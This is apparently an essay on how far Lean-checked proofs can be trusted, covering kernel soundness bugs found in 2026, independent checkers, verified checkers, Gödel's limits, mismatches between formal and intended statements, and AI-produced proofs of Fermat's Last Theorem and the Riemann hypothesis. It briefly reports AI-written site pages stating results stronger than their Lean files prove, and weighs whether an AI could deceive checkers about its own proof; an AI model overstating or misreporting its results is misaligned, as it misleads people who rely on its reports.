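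### The trusted base

That guarantee comes with conditions, such as a correct kernel and a sandbox that no program can escape from. Together with everything else that has to work, they form the trusted base:

| Part | What people take on trust |
|---|---|
| Logic | The axioms and rules do not lead to a contradiction |
| Kernel code | The program applies those rules correctly |
| Compiler and runtime | The machine instructions do what the kernel's source code describes |
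| Operating system and sandbox | No other program changes the kernel, the proof or the verdict |
| Hardware | The processor and memory work properly |

A program with correct Lean proofs can still fail because of a bug in Lean's runtime, the set of routines that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes how a programmer showed this in April 2026 with a data-compression program called lean-zip. AI agents had written lean-zip and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code had been verified, then told a Claude agent to attack it. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one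 in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assume to be correct. It also found a way to crash lean-zip through the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

The compiler belongs to the trusted base in a second way when a proof uses compiled code to do a calculation. This is faster than having the kernel do it, but the proof is then only as reliable as the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition in an extreme case. The company's researchers used that disagreement to derive a contradiction, and then used the contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the remaining disagreement within five days. The kernel was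 not at fault. Lean's list of the axioms behind the "proof" would have included an extra one, which records that the proof relies on compiled code. Comparator rejects a proof with such an axiom unless the user has allowed it.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

A soundness bug in the kernel is more serious, because no list of axioms reveals it. A single bug that lets the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction is enough to "prove" anything, since in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement.

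Lean's developers fixed the first of the summer's bugs on July 22. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a set of release notes in the Lean Language Reference, credits the discovery to Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A finished definition must not refer to a variable that nothing has introduced. The kernel checked this for theorems and ordinary definitions but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. To exploit the gap, an attacker needed a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a metaprogram already had easier ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

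Comparator did not protect users from the next bug. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it.

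Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the problem to a missing check. De Moura, who created Lean, considers it a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. They might define a tree, for example, as a node with a list of smaller trees. Because the tree type appears inside the list type, the kernel constructs an auxiliary type to handle it. If the enclosing type had a parameter that wasn't used in building its members, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Lean's developers submitted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

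Nanoda did check that parameter, but the old copy had an unrelated bug. It failed to check one detail when a proof takes a component out of a structure, as the small proof above does with the halves of a pair. Kumar's file put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

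These discoveries set off a wider search, much of it with AI. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes of August 10, lists fixes for three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth. One was in Lean's module system, and another came from a clash between users' names and names the kernel uses internally. Neither affected comparator. The third was in how the kernel recognizes which types are statements, and it could let a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. All these fixes came out within two weeks of the Collatz fix.

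In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs discovered in Lean's kernel, in the other Lean checkers and in other proof assistants. Long before AI systems could help with the search, people were finding about one critical bug a year in Rocq's kernel, by its developers' own count.

Constant use by many people was one reason to trust Coq more than a program written for a single theorem. The Collatz bug shows the limit of that argument. Ordinary users write definitions in Lean's input language, and the part of Lean that processes this language would have caught the invalid expression before it reached the kernel, so years of daily use could never have exposed the bug. Heavy use is good evidence that a kernel catches honest mistakes, but weak evidence that it rejects invalid inputs that only an attacker would construct.

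Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Still, several people showed in a few weeks that AI systems can help find such bugs.

### More checkers

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers. A bug in one checker will probably be missing from another written independently, and a false proof has to get past both. In January 2026 Breitner was already planning a public testing ground for checkers. He wrote that the only question there would be whether a text file with an exported proof is good or bad (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). By late November the Lean Kernel Arena was comparing 36 checkers. Thirteen were written in Rust, the most common language, and others were in Haskell, COBOL, Fortran, assembly language and the typesetting language TeX.

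The Arena gives each checker 97 invalid proofs to reject, 150 valid ones to accept, and 30 corner cases with no official answer. Checkers may decline a test that uses a feature they don't support. The ranking depends first on how many invalid proofs a checker accepts, because rejecting a valid proof is only an inconvenience. In late November, the current version of Lean's kernel got all 247 right. Nanoda accepted no invalid proofs but declined two valid ones. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those accepted the same one.

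Those six had mostly different authors and languages, so separately written checkers can have overlapping errors, a form of correlated failure. Some checkers are not written separately. The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker “lean4lean”* notes that lean4lean derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, as it did in July. An attacker can also combine two unrelated bugs, as Kumar's file did. A second checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs two bugs at once, both in versions people are using.

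Paulson's statement that no independent checker has caught a kernel's error may well be true historically. But an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file, and de Moura advised keeping both programs current. The August release notes describe another bug that an external checker would have stopped. Since version 4.35.0, one command can run a proof through Lean's kernel and four others. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the same command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

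### A checker with its own proof

Adding checkers makes a shared gap less likely but can never show that there isn't one. That takes a proof about the checker itself.

Mario Carneiro has worked on this for years. His Lean4Lean project is both a checker and an attempt to use Lean to prove that checker correct. In 2019 he proved that the logic of an earlier version of Lean was sound, but *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that the next version handled nested types (such as a tree that contains a list of trees) in a way the old proof did not cover. He concludes that people will make mistakes in both the theory and the program, so a project needs a process that prevents or corrects them, and starting again with good intentions is not enough. Verification had already exposed one soundness bug by then. The Collatz bug was in a part he had not yet verified, and de Moura writes that finishing the verification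 would have uncovered it.

Breitner did not want to wait, so on July 30, two days after the Collatz fix, he began directing Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. After some weeks it could handle a large part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but justifying every step made it too slow. He abandoned it for con-leche, a checker whose proof is done once and covers every run. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his close supervision.

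The proof gives every Lean expression a meaning in set theory. A type stands for a set, and an expression of that type stands for a member of the set. If con-leche finds that two expressions are equal, they must stand for the same object. If it finds that an expression has a certain type, the object that the expression stands for must belong to that type's set. The statement "false" stands for the empty set. An accepted proof of "false" would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept one. The same argument covers every feature that con-leche supports, including the nested types that caused the trouble in July.

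This removes programming mistakes in the checker's logic as a source of false theorems, without making the checker slower. On all of Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. It supports fewer features. In the Arena, it declined three invalid proofs and six valid ones, but gave correct results for all the others.

Con-leche is written in Lean, so users must still trust Lean's compiler and runtime, and a bug in either could make it give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into a Rust version called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura argues that the same bug is very unlikely to occur in the compilers or runtimes of both languages, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such bugs.

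The case for trusting con-leche is also circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and people wanted con-leche because they had found bugs in that kernel. In practice this is not very worrying. The kernel would have had to accept a false proof about con-leche through a bug that remained after the summer's search, and an honest author is unlikely to trigger one by accident. Other checkers can also recheck the proof, and the Arena uses con-leche's own code as one of its large test cases. However, all these checkers apply the same logic, so none of them could detect an inconsistency in the logic itself.

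### Why the regress ends in an assumption

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability for science. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that this consistency can't be proved without assuming something further.

The theorem applies to any formal system T that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can encode them as numbers and write the claim "no proof in T ends in a contradiction" as a statement about numbers, called Con(T). Gödel showed that if T is consistent, T cannot prove Con(T).

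The argument uses a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G". Suppose T did prove G. Checking a given proof is a routine calculation, so T could also prove that T proves G. That is the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and so G is true. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

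Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

If con-leche accepted every proof that Lean's logic allows, then proving in Lean, with no added assumptions, that con-leche never accepts a contradiction would also prove that Lean's logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, such a proof could exist only if the logic were inconsistent. Breitner's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the set theory in which it interprets Lean is consistent. MetaCoq, a project to verify a checker for Rocq, also has to make an assumption, that calculations in Rocq's logic always end. In 2006, John Harrison, the author of HOL Light, tried two ways around the theorem. He used HOL Light to prove the consistency of a weaker version of its logic that lacks the axiom that an infinite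 set exists. Then he added an axiom that a very large set exists and proved the original logic consistent.

Mathematicians know fairly precisely what they must assume for Lean's logic to be consistent. The logic is about as strong as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with axioms for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. If that theory is consistent, so is Lean's logic. Proving that theory consistent requires a stronger one, whose own consistency is then in question.

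People therefore have to accept some theory without proof. They accept set theory because its axioms describe a fairly clear picture of what sets are, and because mathematicians have worked with it for about a century without finding a contradiction. These are good reasons, but they are partly empirical, much as Detlefsen and Luker said of the evidence for calculations. The bugs of 2026 also suggest that the logic is not the weakest part of the trusted base. All the bugs that Lean's developers explained in detail were programming mistakes, and a proof like con-leche's can rule out many mistakes of that kind.

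## Whether the statement proved is the statement meant

A kernel with no bugs, working in a consistent logic, confirms that a proof proves its formal statement. It can't confirm that the formal statement expresses what people meant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, gives an example that amounts to this line of Lean:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
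```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". The statement is false, though Lean accepts it as well-formed and it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* never equals *zⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would do little damage, because anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail and eventually find out why. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone adds the missing condition but types `x < 0` instead of `x > 0`. No natural number is less than zero, so the new statement covers no cases, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. The kernel has worked correctly, so someone has to compare the statement with the intended theorem to notice the error.

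### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Buzzard listed four questions to ask when somebody claims that a proof "is checked in Lean", particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Lean code released with a paper sometimes doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though a reader can easily assume that it does. OpenAI released Lean code with roughly 290 of its results in October 2026, and Buzzard writes that for about 38 of them the main theorem is missing from the code. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that dates from 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard finds impressive, but that corollary is not the conjecture.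 OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the formalizations were unfinished.

People also overstate what their own files prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a self-audit of a website written by AI models, which applied Buzzard's questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. The audit listed twenty further discrepancies. In most of them, a file proved something exact about its own definition, but the page stated the result for the thing the definition was meant to represent.

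Code compiles if Lean can process every file without an error. Until someone has seen it compile, the code is only text that looks like a proof. Code that compiles can also stop compiling later. Two of the website's 26 files no longer compiled under the current version of Lean, though nobody had changed them.

Lean code that compiles may not prove what it appears to prove. An author can leave a gap with the keyword `sorry`, which Lean allows with a warning, or assume the hard part as an axiom. A devious author could redefine a familiar term, so that the theorem looks right but is about something else. Comparator guards against all three. It checks that the author's theorem and the definitions behind it match those in the user's own file, called the challenge file, and it rejects any axiom the user hasn't allowed.

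Reservoir's sample settings permit Lean's three standard axioms, all of which mathematicians use routinely. Roughly, the axioms allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to treat related objects as one (as when ½ and 2/4 count as the same number), and to choose an element from any nonempty collection.

That leaves kernel bugs, like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which people guard against by running several checkers.

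### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

In August 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement to be proved. A team of Claude agents wrote the rest, about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, in eleven days, building on Mathlib and two earlier projects.

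Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib does, and that it then passed comparator. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* adds that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib.

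Nobody needs to read the other 29,510 statements to trust the last one. The agents misstated some of them, but they usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. They could not have proved a false statement that they missed, and a statement that was too weak would not have been enough to prove the next step. A missing case would also have stopped the proof. Buzzard notes that the new argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards, and that an earlier formal proof deals with smaller ones. A referee would have to check that the two together cover every case. Here the final statement covers every exponent above 2, so the kernel would have rejected a proof with a gap between them. The final statement itself has no such protection, because no later step depends on it.

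This is enough for people who want to know whether the theorem is true, but not for people who want to know whether a particular written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that an AI system can be given. The simpler one is to find any proof that Lean accepts of a theorem that people have already translated correctly. The other is to translate an entire text, including every definition and argument, without changing its meaning. A system that succeeds at the simpler task may have replaced a faulty step in the written proof with a sound one, in which case the Lean proof is not evidence that the written one is correct. They argue that this kind of mismatch exists between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the accompanying Lean proof.

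Bastounis and colleagues also prove that removing the ambiguities from mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but people can still translate one short, familiar statement and agree that they got it right.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state because it only involves whole numbers and powers. Other statements involve objects that Mathlib doesn't define yet, so readers have to check new definitions as well. Buzzard's main example is the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about the geometry of spaces defined by polynomial equations. A Lean version proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

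The classification of finite simple groups poses the same difficulty. Axiom's formal proof contains 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other declarations, by Cureton and colleagues' count, and readers can skip almost all of them. But the theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so somebody has to confirm that the list is correct. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups on it. The formal statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Its file imports more than 250,000 lines from that library, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that matter. In November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

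Buzzard thinks that by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. For example, the list includes the alternating groups on five or more symbols. If someone had typed "eight or more", the list would be missing the alternating group on seven symbols, which appears nowhere else on it. The theorem would be false, and nobody could have proved it. A wrong definition of a sporadic group would usually leave that group off the list too.

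But suppose someone had typed "four or more". The list would then include a group that isn't simple, yet the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true and provable. In the extreme case, a definition could be so loose that every simple group satisfied it, which would make the theorem trivial. A proof therefore shows that the list leaves nothing out, but people have to examine the definitions to find out whether it includes too much.

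Experts can also check a formal definition by looking at what has been proved about it. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructed eight of the infinite families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, and proved how many elements each group has and that it is simple. If a definition is meant to describe the sporadic group M₂₄, a proof that it gives a simple group with 244,823,040 elements is strong evidence that it does. Höhn also proved in several classical cases that two different constructions give the same group. A group theorist can recognize facts like these much faster than they can follow a long construction in code. The atlas does not yet include the other eleven sporadic groups, among them the Monster.

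### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and no comments, but no paper. Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long" and wrote that he intended to do his best to understand it.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. When the real part of a complex number *s* is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it in a unique way to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes are distributed. Mathlib already contained a formal version, which Sutherland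 reproduces. It is equivalent to this:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is ½. The details need the same care as in Buzzard's example. The natural numbers start at zero, so −2(*n* + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the trivial zeros. `1 / 2` means one half here because Lean is comparing it with a real number, but it can mean 0 elsewhere because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. The statement excludes *s* = 1 because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to give the zeta function some value at 1.

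The reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Mathlib's definition is technical, but the library contains proofs that the function equals the sum above wherever the real part of *s* exceeds 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and only the zeta function has both properties.

Someone who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can instead check the statement of Robin's inequality, which doesn't use that function and is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It states that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than *e*^γ · *n* · ln ln *n*, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that people obtained the inequality by combining Alpöge's proof with earlier formal work.

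Alpöge's archive also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families, so anyone who read only the headline could misunderstand which theorem was proved, even though the Lean statement was exact.

### How people checked it

On November 21 the communities that develop Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their grounds, arranged by Buzzard's questions:

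| Question | Grounds for certification |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Comparator and a separate tool in con-leche both matched the theorem to Mathlib's |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the proof |

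Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had most of these results on the day of the announcement. All the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC. By 22:05, Lean's kernel had rechecked each file, nanoda had accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes, and con-leche had confirmed the statements. The theorems used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof with the official ones, byte for byte, and found no differences. This check mattered because an author could have kept the name `riemannZeta` and changed its definition.

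The communities published their certificate at 13:55 UTC the next day, before all the tests had finished. Lean's kernel had rechecked the files one at a time, but on the morning of November 22 it was still checking the single exported proof, and the last part of the comparator run was still going. Buzzard had said he was waiting for comparator. Maier also notes that some of the code skips the checks Lean normally makes before an expression reaches the kernel, so the result depended heavily on the kernels being right.

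The remaining doubts soon stopped mattering because the proof was rewritten and checked again. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a new proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed a full comparator run with six kernels the next day, in five hours. His computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with it.

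### Why a day was enough

Referees spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture and still could not certify all of it. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked a far longer proof in about a day, because experts had already vetted the statement, which was the part that needed human judgment. Those experts had worked independently of Alpöge and had no proof of the statement to defend at the time. The rest was computation, which many people could repeat at the same time without dividing up the proof or understanding any of it.

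They also didn't need to form an opinion of Alpöge or his employer. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which gave people an obvious reason to be suspicious. Early reports mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, but *Hypothèse de Riemann* (Adrien, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted he had been joking about the length. Neither fact affected the checks. People treated another proof, announced the same day on a mathematician's blog, in the older way. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) doubted it because of what he had heard about its author's earlier claims, but warned readers not to give such reports much weight.

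It is harder to avoid relying on Claude. Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An AI system's report that its own proof has passed would be poor evidence by itself. But Sutherland and Rubinstein published their logs and the means to repeat the checks, dozens of other people compiled the archive, and Chris Bailey's nanoda and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean also accepted the proof. To mislead everyone, Claude would have had to deceive people who could rerun the same test on their own machines.

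None of this would have been enough if the statement had not been short and familiar. Suppose Alpöge's archive had contained a proof of the Hodge conjecture. The computers might have finished just as quickly, and comparator could have confirmed that the proof matched the challenge file. But the challenge file would have depended on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, and geometers who also knew Lean would have had to decide whether those lines described the objects they study. They could not have done that responsibly in a day, even if more kernels had checked the proof.

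## Whether a proof can be trusted if nobody understands it

Within days of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians had very good reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but they could not explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Critics of such proofs often conflate two complaints. The first is that a proof nobody has read is less likely to be correct, and the second is that it is worth less even if it is correct. Someone can accept either without the other, and the evidence for the second is much better.

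### The argument of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the first complaint in 1979, when some computer scientists hoped to prove every important program correct. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that such proofs could never give anyone confidence in a program.

The first premise of De Millo and colleagues is that theorems become reliable through a social process, in which a written proof is only one step. Someone who thinks they have a proof explains it to a colleague at a blackboard. If the colleague finds it plausible, the author writes it up, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers who like the result put it in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. If the theorem is false, these steps give people many chances to notice.

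Their second premise is that nobody will ever do this with the formal verification of a program. Verifying even a small program can take dozens of pages of trivial steps. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would explain that proof at a blackboard or borrow an idea from it. They concluded that people could only believe it blindly or not at all, and that an automatic verifier would not help.

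They had other objections that apply only to software. Real specifications are long and peculiar (the payroll of the French national railways needed more than 3,000 pay rates), and they change so often that a verification might be out of date before anyone finished it. De Millo and colleagues also feared that designers who believed a program could not fail would remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had already written that they made no special provision for handling errors, because verified programs should not have any.

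The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. Reading and use may be how theorems have usually become reliable, but the argument holds only if there is no other way. One of the paper's own examples suggests that they are not a very good way. An American and a Japanese group of topologists had announced contradictory results about a homotopy group, an algebraic object that records the ways to map a sphere into a space. They exchanged proofs, and each group had a strong motive to find the other's mistake, but neither could. The Japanese group withdrew its result to reconsider only when a third group obtained the American answer by another route. De Millo and colleagues took this to show how little a proof settles by itself. It also shows that experts can read a false proof closely and miss the error, which is the kind of failure a kernel prevents.

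### From the first replies to working proof assistants

The journal printed a batch of letters that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Lamport, Maurer and others, 1979). Most of the correspondents were delighted with the paper, but two defended verification at length. Leslie Lamport compared a program without any argument for its correctness to a conjecture, and did not believe that mathematicians decide by vote whether a theorem is correct. W. D. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. People had objected to compilers on similar grounds, then learned to trust them.

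Maurer also denied that a small change to a program invalidates its whole verification. A program with a main part and *n* subroutines can be verified as *n* + 1 separate results, most of which still hold when one subroutine changes. He conceded the point about specifications, since "we have no way of proving what users want". De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that verification caught errors as well as ordinary testing did, which was a fair objection in 1979. Maurer himself estimated that verifying a two-page program for writing cheques would cost about $10,000, and admitted that this wasn't worth it.

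The comparison with compilers is good, but it keeps more of the 1979 argument than Maurer may have intended. People trust a compiler because many of them use it, complain about it and repair it. This is still a social process, but people apply it to the compiler rather than to its output. Similarly, people have read Lean's kernel, tried to break it and written rival kernels, and they don't have to do the same for each proof it accepts.

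In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised an objection that applies whether or not anyone reads the proof. As Kallel and El Louadi (2026) summarize it in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, a formal proof establishes relations between formal objects, so it can't establish that one of those objects matches something outside the formal system, such as the behaviour of a physical machine. Checking the match formally requires a formal description of the machine, and the same question then arises about that description.

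By 2009 several predictions made in 1979 looked wrong. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) cited formal correctness proofs for hardware components, optimizing compilers and parts of operating systems. De Millo and colleagues had quoted an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take 2,000 pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis, and had called a proof from first principles almost inconceivably long. Asperti and colleagues replied that a checker avoids this expansion by checking each lemma once and then using the result. Now that computers do the checking, length has proved a minor obstacle, as the 43.1 million lines on finite simple groups show.

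Asperti and colleagues also thought it was a mistake to treat formal and social checking as opposites, since people who write formal proofs share libraries and criticize one another's definitions. Lamport similarly complains, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), that the 1979 paper contrasted a reasonable style of engineering without verification with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he credits the paper with excellent observations.

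### The argument returns in 2026

Two of the original critics, DeMillo and Lipton, responded to OpenAI's release of 722 papers. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call the release industrial pollution and make three objections, about specification, regress and utility.

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the problem of specification with Euler's formula, which says that a solid with flat faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where the letters count its corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they found a definition that excluded such solids. DeMillo and Lipton infer that an AI system may give a flawless proof of the wrong statement, which is a real danger. They also predict that for truly interesting theorems, definitions will need refining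 forever, so provers will always report failure. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit that prediction well.

Their second objection is that a reader who trusts a Lean proof must also trust everything in the trusted base. They cite the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and warn that one false lemma in a shared library would let people prove anything. The logic is right, but whenever someone repairs a kernel or writes a new one, anyone can use it to recheck the whole formal library, which isn't possible with a library of journals.

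Some of their evidence is also weaker than it looks. They blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean, but the two programs had unrelated bugs. They treat OpenAI's withdrawn papers as a sign that automated proof is fragile, but none of the three that Xena reports came with Lean code, so they are little evidence against Lean.

DeMillo and Lipton's second complaint is about usefulness. They write that an unreadable verified proof conveys a single bit of information. This objection applies even if the statement is right and the kernel is perfect, so it doesn't depend on their arguments about correctness.

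The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand. In principle, a mathematician can go through such a proof alone and have reasons to believe the result that don't rest on anyone's word. Mathematical practice supports their view. Since Hilbert, mathematicians have officially defined a proof as a formal proof, but Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, calls this definition a convenient lie and knows of nobody who ever submitted an article written that way.

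Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts, he describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic. He thinks human scepticism also changes the doubter's mental picture, and borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who doubts this can try to picture a third point, and will see why there isn't one when they fail. A certificate from Lean would leave their mental picture unchanged.

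"Appeal to authority" describes a newspaper reader who hears that Lean accepted a proof. It fits Sutherland less well because he ran the checkers himself. Anybody with a large enough computer could do the same, whereas nobody could check the claims of Tymoczko's Martian that way. Sutherland still relied partly on testimony, since he trusted other people's judgment of the kernels and of Mathlib's definitions. But De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians routinely trust one another for results outside their own field. Somebody who cited the classification of finite simple groups in 1985 relied on far more testimony than Sutherland did.

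### When experts run short

Kallel and El Louadi worry less about whether kernels can be trusted than about who will read the statements. They compare two announcements by OpenAI. On May 20, 2026, the company reported that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians posted a short version that they had digested and verified, and others soon accepted it. On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof. One was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about whether the groups in the proof met one of the conjecture's conditions.

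The ten proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, but the files that state the theorems came to only 55.6 kilobytes, so length was not the problem. However, those files contained 218 definitions of their own where they might have used Mathlib's. The Connes statement needed 22 such definitions in its 223 lines. To approve it, someone has to know the relevant algebra, read Lean fluently, and be willing to spend days on another organization's claim. OpenAI's records listed AI agents as the reviewers.

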